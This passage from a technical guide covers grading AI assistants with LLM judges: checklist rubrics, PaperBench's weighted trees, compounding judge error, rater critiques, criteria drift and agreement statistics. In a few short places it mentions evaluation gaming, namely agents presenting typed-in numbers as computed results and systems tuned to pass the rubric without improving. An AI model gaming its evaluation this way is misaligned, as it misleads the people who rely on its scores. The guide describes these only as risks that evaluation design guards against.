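*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaces rating scales with checklists of yes/no questions to reduce disagreement between judge models. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, in which a model writes the questions from the task's instructions.

A blog post on the paper, NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, describes how this works. A model first summarises the instructions as a list of explicit requirements, then turns each requirement into yes/no questions. The prompt for these two steps is the same for every task. The questions fall into groups called dimensions, such as coherence or factual consistency. A judge answers each question independently, and the score for a dimension is

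number of "yes" answers ÷ number of questions in the dimension

The overall score is the share of "yes" answers across all the questions, so a dimension with eight questions counts for twice as much as one with four, even if nobody intended that weighting. If a summary passes all eight questions about fluency and two of four about consistency, its overall score is 10/12, or 83%, whereas the average of its two dimension scores is 75%.

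Cho and colleagues compared BinEval's scores with human ratings of summaries and dialogue. They also compared it with two other methods, G-Eval and UniEval. In G-Eval, a judge reasons step by step and then gives a single score per dimension. UniEval asks a small model one yes/no question per dimension and, as NotesByLex's *UniEval* explains, uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, BinEval with a Claude model had the highest average rank correlation with the human ratings (0.563, where 1 means the same order). It led on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 did better on relevance. BinEval also had the best average on the dialogue benchmark, and it narrowly beat G-Eval on QAGS, a test of whether summaries are faithful to their source.

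Part of BinEval's lead on SummEval could come from using a different model. But it also did better than both rivals with gpt-oss, a weaker open model, so the questions probably explain some of the lead. UniEval's fluency scores had almost no correlation with people's, which suggests that one question was too few.

Developers can also use the answers to find which questions need work. Cho and colleagues had models rewrite the judge's prompt based on where its answers disagreed with human ratings or with a stronger model. This raised correlation on three of the four dimensions, by up to 0.136, but again not on relevance. Whether a summary picks out what matters depends on the whole source, and a list of separate checks may not capture it. This is a reason for the shop to split "follows the handoff policy" before "was helpful".

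### PaperBench: a weighted tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, splits rubrics on a large scale. It tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the team built rubrics that a judge could use.

Each rubric is a tree. The root is a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The branches below it cover individual contributions, and they keep dividing until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, get a pass or a fail. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper. Every requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent, based on importance rather than difficulty. A parent's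 score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the final grade.

The leaves come in three types, and the judge sees different evidence for each:

| Type of leaf | What it checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Source code |
| Execution | A particular step ran | Source code and the log of the run |
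| Result match | The results agree with the paper's | The log and the files that the run produced |

The testers run the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so that the agent can't present numbers it typed in as computed results.

The judge grades each leaf in a separate call. With o3-mini as the model, it agreed with human graders on 83% of leaves in five partial replications, at an average cost of 66 dollars per attempt. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the original paper's authors, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics well. A shop with one handoff policy doesn't need 416 leaves, but it can use the same stopping rule and choose the evidence separately for each criterion.

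### Combining the verdicts

Suppose the shop builds a small tree in which handoff has weight 2, refund 3 and tone 1. Refund divides into the right amount (weight 2) and a clear explanation (weight 1). A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the shares along its path from the root. The right amount therefore counts for 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. Handoff also counts for a third, and explanation and tone count for a sixth each.

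A test in which every customer asks to speak to a person might compare two versions of the assistant. Version A fails to open a transfer in 10% of sessions and makes no other mistakes. Version B always opens one but is rude in 20% of sessions.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Pass-all rate (sessions that pass every criterion) | 90% | 80% |
| Sessions that fail a release-blocking criterion (handoff) | 10% | 0% |

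The weighted score doesn't distinguish between the two versions. The pass-all rate is higher for A, because a rude reply counts as a failure just as a missing transfer does. If the shop considers a missing transfer unacceptable and a rude reply only unfortunate, it should release B, and only the release-blocking criterion shows this.

hamel.dev recommends the pass-all rate as the simplest single number, provided that readers can also see the pass rate for each criterion. It also suggests grouping criteria by theme or by seriousness, with one pass-all rate for failures that should block a release and another for those the team can tolerate. Husain discourages complicated weights there for the same reason as 1-to-5 scores: nobody can tell what a change in the number means for users.

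Weights make more sense in PaperBench, where partial progress matters and almost no attempt would pass every leaf. Some benchmarks combine the approaches. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, awards points for meeting requirements and deducts them for errors, but a critical error caps the total.

### How errors compound

Each criterion added to a pass-all rubric gives the judge another chance to fail a flawless output by mistake. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that a flawless output passes all ten criteria is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table gives this probability for other accuracies and numbers of criteria.

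| Accuracy on each criterion | 3 criteria | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a flawless output to pass all ten criteria 95% of the time, the judge must be right about each one 99.5% of the time.

Wrongly passed outputs rarely offset the wrongly failed ones. An output with one flaw passes only if the judge misses the flaw and makes no mistakes on the other nine criteria, which happens about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹). If 80% of the shop's sessions are flawless and the rest have one flaw each, the judge reports a pass-all rate of about 49%, and more than 60% of the sessions it fails are flawless. If the assistant improves so that 90% of sessions are flawless, the reported rate rises only to 54%.

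The judge's errors may not be independent. If it tends to make them on the same confusing sessions, more flawless outputs pass, up to 95% if the errors on every criterion fall on the same sessions. If no two errors fall on the same session, only 50% pass. The shop can measure the actual rate by running the judge on sessions that the head of customer service has passed on every criterion.

Grading errors affect an average score much less than a pass-all rate. A flawless output graded on ten criteria at 95% accuracy still scores 95% on average, which is one reason PaperBench can work with a judge that is right about only 83% of leaf criteria. But averaging doesn't remove consistent bias, so a judge that is too lenient on every criterion still inflates the total. A pass-all rate is more reliable when the list is short. With two release-blocking criteria at 95% accuracy, a flawless output passes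 both 90% of the time.

### One call per criterion or one for the whole list

A judge can grade all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the grades for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in both models and people who scored essays. The judges' median halo correlation was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The human raters' correlations were higher, at 0.36 to 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 to 0.59 on the second. If halo is the concern, human raters should also grade one criterion at a time.

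Pan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for separate calls. When judges wrote a reason before each verdict, separate calls raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on passes and on fails) from 70% to 77% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70% to 82% for GPT-4.1.

The test's design favours this result, though. It includes only criteria on which four models disagreed when each graded the whole list in one call, so it concentrates on cases where whole-list grading had already proved unreliable. The reference labels also depend on grading one criterion at a time, because they came from models that graded that way or reviewed the reasons those models had given. Two people who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them.

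*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used human labels to compare grading the whole list of criteria at once with grading each criterion separately, and found no consistent advantage for either method. Three judge models graded 1,021 outputs from seven benchmarks both ways, which gave 27 comparisons. The two methods were equivalent to within 5 points in 16 comparisons, including all six that used only yes/no criteria. Whole-list grading was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two, and the other seven were inconclusive.

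Individual verdicts changed more than the averages did. Between 12% and 24% of verdicts differed between the two methods, depending on the judge, while repeating the same whole-list request on a sample changed only 7% to 14%. A team should therefore check its judge with the method it plans to use. The lists had at most eight criteria per output, so the result may not hold for a list of thirty.

The added cost of using a separate call for each criterion depends on the length of the output being graded. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, separate calls meant 4.9 times as many requests but only 1.2 to 1.8 times the cost, because most of the cost came from the judges' verdicts and explanations, which they had to write for every criterion either way. The outputs in that experiment were fairly short. With a long support session, the cost would rise more steeply because the judge would have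 to reread the whole record for each criterion. Putting the session before the criterion in the prompt could reduce the cost, since many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have already processed it.

Other results also suggest that extra calls often make little difference. *BADGER* (2026), a framework for testing business assistants, scored six qualities on 50 cases, both in a single call and in separate calls. The scores differed by less than 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, and the single call cut evaluation time by about 65%. *SESSE* (2026) split comparisons between two answers into many small questions, using about 282 model calls per example. With capable judges, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a judge that reasoned about the answers as a whole. The small questions did show why an answer lost, which a single choice doesn't.

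Grading a short list of yes/no criteria in one call is a reasonable place to start. Separate calls are worth testing if the list is long, the criteria need different evidence, or the judge keeps missing the same item.

### Objections to lists of criteria

The most serious objection is that an output can pass every criterion and still be poor. hamel.dev describes a support assistant that escalates refunds exactly as the policy requires but frustrates customers in a way the team notices only after reading several sessions. BinEval's trouble with relevance suggests the same problem, and *SESSE* lost accuracy on code and reasoning, where small questions can't establish whether a program runs or a derivation holds.

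A list can't fix this alone, but an overall verdict can limit the damage. The head of customer service can give each session in her sample an overall pass or fail before she looks at the criteria. If she fails a session that passes every criterion, the list is missing something. If such sessions keep turning up and nobody can explain what is wrong with them, the shop should keep the overall verdict and stop adding criteria.

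Overlapping criteria can penalize an output twice for one mistake. If the list includes both "transfers customers who ask for a person" and "follows the escalation policy", a missed transfer fails both, and a weighted score drops twice. The pass-all rate doesn't fall any further, but the extra criterion gives the judge another chance to fail a good session by mistake. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into finer ones and then removes those that overlap or conflict. *AgenticFinBench* instead combines all the items into one score in which each error counts once. Some overlap is deliberate. In PaperBench, an agent that never writes the code for an experiment also fails the execution and result criteria for it, while an agent that writes good code but doesn't run it gets partial credit.

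Weights can be criticized as arbitrary. In the shop's tree, versions A and B tied. Raising the weight of handoff from 2 to 3 puts B ahead, by 97.1% to 95.7%, and raising the weight of tone from 1 to 2 puts A ahead, by 97.1% to 94.3%. Equal weights are also a choice, so leaving weights out doesn't avoid the problem. The shop can test how much the weights matter by recalculating the result under several plausible sets. If the ranking changes, the shop has to decide which failure it minds more, and it can do that directly with a release-blocking criterion.

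Finally, developers can tune a system to satisfy the list without making it better. Starace and colleagues hid the PaperBench rubric from the agents for this reason. Their results also show how much easier criteria can raise a system's score, even without gaming. On a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only whether the code looks right, OpenAI's o1 scored 43%. When the code also had to run and reproduce the paper's results, it scored 24%, and its scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48). The shop's equivalent of the easier version would be to grade whether the assistant promised a transfer instead of whether a person joined the session. Checking whether a person joined removes that shortcut, and withholding a few criteria and sessions from the people who tune the assistant makes other shortcuts easier to detect.

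## Critiques and the causes of disagreement

Separate criteria show which requirement an output failed, but two raters can still give opposite verdicts on the same criterion. One rater may have missed a message, or the two may want different policies. The labels are the same in both cases, but written critiques usually show which caused the disagreement.

### What a useful critique contains

Suppose a customer with a leaking coffee machine writes at 22:40, "Can I speak to somebody about this?" The assistant asks for an order number that she has already given, then books a phone call from the shop for nine the next morning. It doesn't open a transfer. The head of customer service fails the session. Her critique could be as short as "Should have escalated", or it could read like this:

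> The customer asked to speak to somebody, and the rubric requires a transfer in the assistant's next reply. The assistant booked a call for the next morning instead, so the session fails. It also asked for an order number it already had, which is annoying but doesn't affect this criterion.

The longer critique gives the deciding fact, the rule she applied, and a flaw that didn't affect the verdict. A developer couldn't tell from the short one whether the assistant overlooked the request, reacted too late or offered the wrong thing. Husain's guide on hamel.dev lists terse critiques among the common mistakes in judges' prompts.

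Even a long critique can leave out the rule that decided the verdict. In one of Husain's examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the customer to confirm. In another, the assistant asks for an account number without first checking who the customer is. Both critiques call the fault a "critical oversight", yet the first reply passes and the second fails. Perhaps the rule is that a security fault outweighs everything else, but it appears in neither critique. In a third example, a reply about a rejected password fails because the advice was generic, showed no sympathy and didn't consider a locked account. Any of these faults might have decided the verdict, so a judge that learned from the example could start failing every reply that lacks sympathy.

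Critiques that mention harmless flaws help a judge learn that those flaws are harmless, and give developers something to fix in sessions that pass. But a critique doesn't have to mention a flaw. Husain's example critique of a correct answer about the capital of France suggests that the assistant could have added interesting facts, which might teach a judge to prefer padding.

Husain and Shankar's question-and-answer guide on hamel.dev advises reviewers to describe what went wrong for the user and leave the technical cause for later. In their experience, reviewers who do this write better notes and get through more sessions. Reviewers should also record problems the model couldn't have avoided, such as a missing tracking link that the assistant can't fetch. If an expert has little time, a colleague can sit with her for an hour and note what she says aloud while she reviews a few sessions.

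### Stating a standard and teaching it

To write the rule down in a critique, the rater has to choose one. A rater who hasn't decided whether a booked call counts as a transfer can still write "Should have escalated", but can't write a longer critique that states the rule without noticing that they haven't decided.

The critiques can then be used as examples in the judge's prompt. Husain's main example is Query Assistant, a tool from the software company Honeycomb that turned plain English requests into database queries. The judge decided whether each query was good. Its prompt contained a description of the query language, some guidelines, and example queries with the expert's critiques and verdicts.

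In one example, a user asked for a count "per hour" and the assistant wrote a query covering one hour (3,600 seconds). The expert failed it, explaining in his critique that "per hour" calls for a range of at least ten hours (36,000 seconds) so that the user can see a pattern across several hours. A judge given only the fail label could not have told which part of the query was wrong.

The examples must be varied and include whatever information the expert used. For the coffee machine, that means the time of the message and the opening hours of the service desk. Husain used the same examples for every query, but he suggests that a more advanced prompt could select examples to suit the output. He doesn't measure how much the critiques help the judge beyond the labels alone. The shop could find out by comparing two judges on the same sessions, one with labels and critiques in its prompt and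 one with only the labels.

### Two verdicts on one session

A second manager grades the coffee-machine session without seeing the first verdict, and passes it:

> The customer asked for a person at 22:40, but the desk closes at 22:00, so the assistant couldn't transfer her. It booked the first call available the next morning, which was the quickest way to get her to a person.

Both managers noticed the request and agree about what the assistant did, but only one critique mentions the closing time. The head of customer service may not have had the opening hours on her screen, or she may have known them and thought that the rubric makes no exception.

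Somebody has to ask her whether she knew the desk was closed. If she didn't, and would have passed the session had she known, the shop should display the opening hours beside every session. If she knew and still thinks that a booked call isn't a transfer, the rubric needs a rule for when the desk is closed. Suppose she discusses it with the second manager and decides that a booked call counts at those times. The developers then add that rule to the rubric, with this session as the example, and give the judge the opening hours. Without the critiques, they would have seen only a pass and a fail, and might have spent a week rewriting the definition of a request, on which nobody disagreed.

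Most disagreements have one of five causes:

| Cause | How it looks in the critiques | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One critique overlooks or contradicts something plain in the session, and its author changes the verdict once somebody points it out. | Correct the label and leave the rubric alone. |
| Missing context | One critique relies on a fact that the other rater couldn't see. | Give every rater the same information, including the judge, and grade again. |
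| Vague criterion | The raters agree on the facts but understand a word in the rule differently. | Add a definition and a borderline example, then regrade the sessions it affects. |
| Different standards | The raters agree on the facts and the wording, but want different policies. | Let the person responsible for the policy decide, and record the reason. |
| Judge's misreading | The judge had the evidence and a clear rule, but its critique describes something that didn't happen or applies a rule that isn't in the rubric. | Change the judge's prompt or examples, or try another model. |

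A written reason can show that an apparent difference of opinion is really a mistake. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate web pages for someone looking for dogs to adopt and to copy out a passage supporting each rating. One worker rated a page "Definitely Not Relevant" but copied out a passage saying that all the dogs listed there needed a new home. A second worker changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant".

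The same researchers had trouble with a dataset whose labels came without reasons. In a pilot, their workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the dataset's official labels. The researchers studied those labels closely, never found an explanation, and switched to another dataset.

Vague criteria and different standards are the hardest causes to tell apart. Writing down both interpretations and asking each rater which one should apply helps distinguish them. If both raters choose the same one, the wording caused the disagreement. If each defends their own, they want different policies, and no definition will resolve the difference.

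A model judge that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose it disagrees with the head of customer service on 20 of 200 sessions. The developers read the critiques and find that she made a mistake in four sessions, the judge wasn't given the opening hours in six, the rubric was vague in five, and the judge misread the session in five. Only the five misreadings are the judge's own mistakes. This is why hamel.dev recommends inspecting some disagreements by hand before letting software tune the prompt. Tuning can't correct a wrong label or supply a missing log.

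More context can also make a judge worse by distracting it. The guide suggests removing one piece of information at a time and checking whether agreement with the human labels falls.

### Three revisions at Honeycomb

Husain reports on hamel.dev that the Honeycomb judge agreed with the expert, Phillip Carter, on more than 90% of queries after three rounds of revision. In each round, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of requests and queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter filled in his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain used the differences to improve the judge's prompt. About half the queries were failures, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only about half the time. On a set with few failures, the same percentage would be much weaker evidence that the judge could grade like Carter.

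Reading the judge's reasoning also made Carter realise that he "wasn't being consistent" about how he judged certain edge cases. Husain has seen the same effect in other projects and believes that building a judge often helps people standardise their criteria.

This is one practitioner's account of one product, and Husain doesn't say how many queries the figure covers. Carter could also see the judge's critiques and verdicts when he wrote his own, so some of the agreement may come from Carter adjusting to the judge rather than the reverse. That isn't necessarily bad, since the judge may have been right about the edge cases, but it makes the 90% a poor guide to how well the judge would match an expert working alone. Having Carter grade a fresh set of queries before he saw the judge's verdicts would have measured that.

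Husain has also seen the process fail, for instance when a chatbot's purpose is too broad, when teams don't use the right expert or write proper critiques, or when they expect more agreement than the task allows.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool called EvalGen. A model suggests criteria for a task, the user edits them, and the model writes several candidate checks for each, as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down and can write what is wrong with the bad ones. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match the user's grades.

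Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to find up to three well-known names in each of 100 tweets, describe each name in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often answers did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

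Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike", and wondered what the rule about hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Others disagreed about the rule, with one not wanting Nike extracted from a hashtag at all and another wanting the name without the symbol.

The preprint adds that several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades. Some regretted choosing criteria before grading anything, and one thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. Participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 for how well the checks matched their grades. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

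The study was small, and its design may have encouraged drift. Most participants were grading somebody else's task for the first time, whereas a head of customer service, for example, already knows which complaints cause trouble. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing common errors and then re-mark the earlier papers.

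Some drift in grading criteria reflects learning, but some may just lower the standard. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have grown used to a model that kept making the mistake. A written reason makes it possible to tell which happened. The shop can also ask whether it would accept the same behaviour from a human employee.

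### What drift does to early labels

Suppose the head of customer service grades 100 sessions. After the 60th, she decides that booking a call counts as a transfer when the desk is closed. She had failed 18 of the first 60 sessions, eight of them for booking a call when the desk was closed, and she fails seven of the last 40. The failure rate drops from 30% to 17.5%, as if the assistant had improved. But under the new rule, ten of the first 60 sessions would fail (16.7%), so the assistant hasn't improved.

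The old labels also distort the judge's measured accuracy. A judge that applied the new rule perfectly would disagree with eight of the 100 labels and appear to be 92% accurate. If two of those eight sessions were examples in the judge's prompt, they would also teach it the abandoned rule.

She therefore has to regrade the sessions that the new rule affects. If she wrote critiques, she can search them for mentions of a booked call instead of rereading all 60 sessions. She should also record the rubric version with each label, so that nobody later mixes verdicts made under different rules. To catch drift that she hasn't noticed, she can regrade 20 of her earliest sessions without looking at her old verdicts.

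Consistency with earlier grades isn't a good aim in itself. An EvalGen participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, only to match previous grades. It is better to change the standard openly and then correct the old labels.

### One expert or several raters

Husain and Shankar recommend on hamel.dev that most small and medium-sized companies give the final say to a single expert, a "benevolent dictator". If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge one session, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad. They make an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures.

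A single expert gives the shop one standard at a time, but EvalGen and Honeycomb show that one person's standard can change without the person noticing. A second rater reveals some of these changes. In the coffee-machine session, a single manager who didn't know the opening hours would have written a clear critique and labeled consistently, and the judge would have learned to fail every session in which the assistant booked a call at night.

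Having several raters helps in this way only if they grade independently before they talk. Husain and Shankar then have them discuss each disagreement, find the part of the rubric that caused it, and agree on a rule for similar cases. The raters add the rule to the rubric and regrade the sessions it affects. If they still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason. The team also measures the raters' agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa.

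Taking a majority vote is quicker, and it works well against slips because raters rarely miss the same message. It works badly when raters have different standards. If three managers think a booked call is enough and two don't, replacing one manager could reverse the verdict even though the session hasn't changed. A vote also hides that the shop hasn't settled its policy, or that more than one verdict is defensible.

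A reasonable compromise is for the shop's head of customer service to decide every case while a second manager independently grades a random quarter of the sessions. The head then reads the critiques wherever the two disagree. This takes much less work than grading everything twice, and it will usually expose a common misunderstanding, though it may miss a rare one.

### Do written reasons improve verdicts?

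The best evidence that giving reasons improves human labels comes from the web-page study by McDonnell and colleagues. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate how relevant 700 pages were to various searches, with five ratings per page. Some workers only gave a rating. Others also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In a third version, one worker gave a rating and an excerpt, and four reviewers each saw both, then kept or changed the rating and explained why.

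The workers gave ratings on a four-point scale, and the researchers reduced these to relevant or not relevant before comparing them with the official labels. Agreement in the table is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Version | Agreement among workers | Accuracy with the fewest workers | Accuracy with five workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.61 | 65% (one worker) | 86% |
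| Rating and excerpt | 0.79 | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Rating and excerpt, then review | 0.85 | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% |

For the first two rows, the researchers ignored what the excerpts said, so the improvement came from requiring workers to supply one. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took little extra time, averaging 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. But they made up only 8% of workers, and beginners were slower.

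The size of the effect is uncertain because the published figures are not fully consistent. If single workers were right 65% of the time and agreed as often as a kappa of 0.61 implies, a majority of five could be right on at most about 78% of pages, but the published figure for a simple majority vote without excerpts is 84%. The researchers combined the votes before reducing the scale to two labels, which may explain part of the gap. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size because the excerpts helped on every measure.

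Worker experience doesn't explain why ratings were more accurate in the version with excerpts. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, using the 43% of the ratings that they hadn't lost. With excerpts, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. Careless workers of either kind may still have avoided the version with excerpts because it was longer.

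The result may not carry over fully to the shop. Having to find a supporting passage discourages people from clicking at random for money, which the head of customer service is unlikely to do. Copying a passage is also different from writing a critique. McDonnell and colleagues chose excerpts partly because Alonso had earlier found that compulsory free-text comments produced many unhelpful remarks. Even marking passages can be slow. It doubled the time annotators needed when Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced the idea in 2007.

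The shop could combine the two by asking raters to quote the deciding message and write a sentence on the rule. A few lines of code can confirm that the quotation appears in the session. This works less well for omissions, such as a missing transfer, because there is no message to quote. In that case, the rater can quote the customer's request and point to where in the log the transfer should be.

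The evidence is mixed on whether similar reasons indicate a correct verdict. In the 2016 study, discarding ratings whose excerpts had little in common with the others raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 ratings for 5,000 pairs of pages and topics, and the same filtering reduced accuracy. Two people can also quote the same message and draw opposite conclusions, as the two managers might have done with the request at 22:40.

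### Reasons given to a judge

*ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges reach better verdicts when given a diagnosis of errors. The judges graded reading-comprehension questions that models had written about a passage. A small, separately trained model first checked each question for ten kinds of error, such as contradicting the passage or asking for something the passage doesn't contain. The researchers added its findings to the judge's prompt and compared this with a prompt that already told the judge to reason step by step.

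One of the tests required a yes/no verdict on whether the passage contained an answer to the question. The table shows the share of correct verdicts with the better of two error detectors.

| Judge | Without the diagnosis | With the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 62.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 86.3% |

The diagnosis helped all four judges, but the two stronger ones improved by less than two points. All four are now old or small, so a current model might gain even less.

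LLaMA-3's scores correlated better with human scores when it was given a better diagnosis. On a pilot set, the correlation was 0.29 without a diagnosis, 0.46 with one from the trained detector and 0.50 with one written by people. General-purpose models were poor detectors without training. When GPT-4o listed the errors, nearly half of those it listed weren't in the reference annotations. A judge that first has to list everything wrong with a session may therefore invent faults and fail the session because of them. Asking the judge for the fact that decides one criterion carries less of that risk.

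*ErrEval* supports giving a judge accurate evidence before it decides. The paper doesn't show that a judge decides better by writing its own critique first, because the judges reasoned before scoring whether or not they were given the diagnosis.

Putting the critique first lets the verdict draw on it, because a language model writes its reply in order. A critique written after the verdict can only justify it. The Honeycomb prompt asked for the critique first for this purpose, and the HealthBench prompt also puts the explanation before the verdict. The argument is weaker for models that reason privately before they reply, since that reasoning may already have determined the verdict. Changing the order takes a minute, so the shop can run both versions on the same labelled sessions and keep the one with fewer errors.

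### When critiques mislead

A judge's critique can sound right without being the reason for its verdict. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that judges described an error correctly but left the score unchanged. Fu and colleagues report that judges sometimes overlooked the diagnosis in their prompt and kept their original judgment. LLaMA-3 gave the top mark to 93.5% of the questions that people had marked down for not matching the intended answer, and still did so for 81.3% when its prompt included a diagnosis.

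The shop can test a critique by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the judge fails a session "because the customer asked for a person and got no transfer". A developer deletes the request from the record, checks that nothing else in the session requires a transfer, and runs the judge again. If the session still fails, the request didn't decide the verdict. The developer can also leave the request in and change something irrelevant, such as the customer's angry tone. If the verdict changes, the tone was affecting it, even though the critique didn't cite it. The developer should run each version a few times, because a judge may change its verdict at random.

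People's critiques have the same weakness. The EvalGen participant who gave bad grades for the sake of consistency could easily have found a fault in each output to write down. A critique is better evidence of what a rater was willing to defend than of what the rater was thinking.

A judge's critique can also bias the person checking it. hamel.dev recommends that people review at least 30 sessions before a model suggests any failures, because early suggestions can bias them and make them miss problems that take product knowledge to notice. This is practical advice rather than a measured effect.

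McDonnell and colleagues found some evidence that seeing another rater's verdict can help. Their reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. If the reviewer's verdict had replaced the first, 96% of the pages would have had the right label. Accuracy with two people was only 85% because the researchers labeled a page "not relevant" whenever the two disagreed.

The study had no reviewers who saw the excerpt without the first rating, so it can't show how much the rating influenced the reviewers' judgments. The four reviewers' high agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because they had all seen the same rating and excerpt. A model's fluent argument may persuade reviewers more than a copied passage does.

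The safest order is for the head of customer service to record her verdict and critique before she sees the judge's, as the clinicians did in *SAFE-Teen*. She can then read the judge's critique and correct her label if she made a mistake, but the shop should keep her first label too. In the earlier example, she and the judge disagreed on 20 of 200 sessions, and four of those disagreements came from her mistakes. Correcting them raises agreement from 90% to 92%, although the judge hasn't changed.

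If she reviews only the disagreements, she will also miss every session in which she and the judge made the same mistake. She should therefore reread a random sample of the sessions on which they agreed, again without seeing either verdict.

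## Measures of agreement for pass/fail verdicts

The simplest way to compare a judge with the head of customer service is to count how often their verdicts match. When most sessions pass, that count makes almost any judge look good, so statisticians have proposed many alternatives. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) mentions a 1988 review that compared 43 measures for unordered labels. A handful is enough for pass/fail verdicts, and all of them are calculated from the same four counts.

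### One table of 200 sessions

Suppose the head of customer service grades 200 sessions on the handoff criterion and fails 20 of them. The judge grades the same sessions without seeing her verdicts.

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Human passes | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of sessions with matching verdicts:

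(12 + 170) / 200 = 0.91

A judge that passed every session without reading it would be right about the 180 passes and wrong about the 20 failures, so its raw agreement would be 0.90. The real judge is right about only two more sessions, even though it catches 12 of the failures.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) write in *Reliability without Validity* that raw agreement is still the usual check on a judge. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 points for the 21 judges they tested. In the shop's table, the same correction lowers it by 39 points.

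### Three corrections for chance

Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, but each calculates the expected agreement differently.

**Cohen's kappa.** The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed this measure in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own failure rate but assigned verdicts at random. The head fails 10% of sessions and the judge fails 11%. By chance, both would fail 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011 of the sessions and both would pass 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.801, so the expected agreement is 0.011 + 0.801 = 0.812. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.52, which means the head and the judge reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

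The judge that passes everything has an expected agreement of 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90. That equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

**Krippendorff's alpha.** Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is 18/200, or 0.09. The two raters gave 400 verdicts in total, 42 fails and 358 passes. The expected disagreement is the probability that two of these verdicts drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 42 × 358 / (400 × 399), or 0.188. Alpha is 1 − 0.09/0.188, or 0.52.

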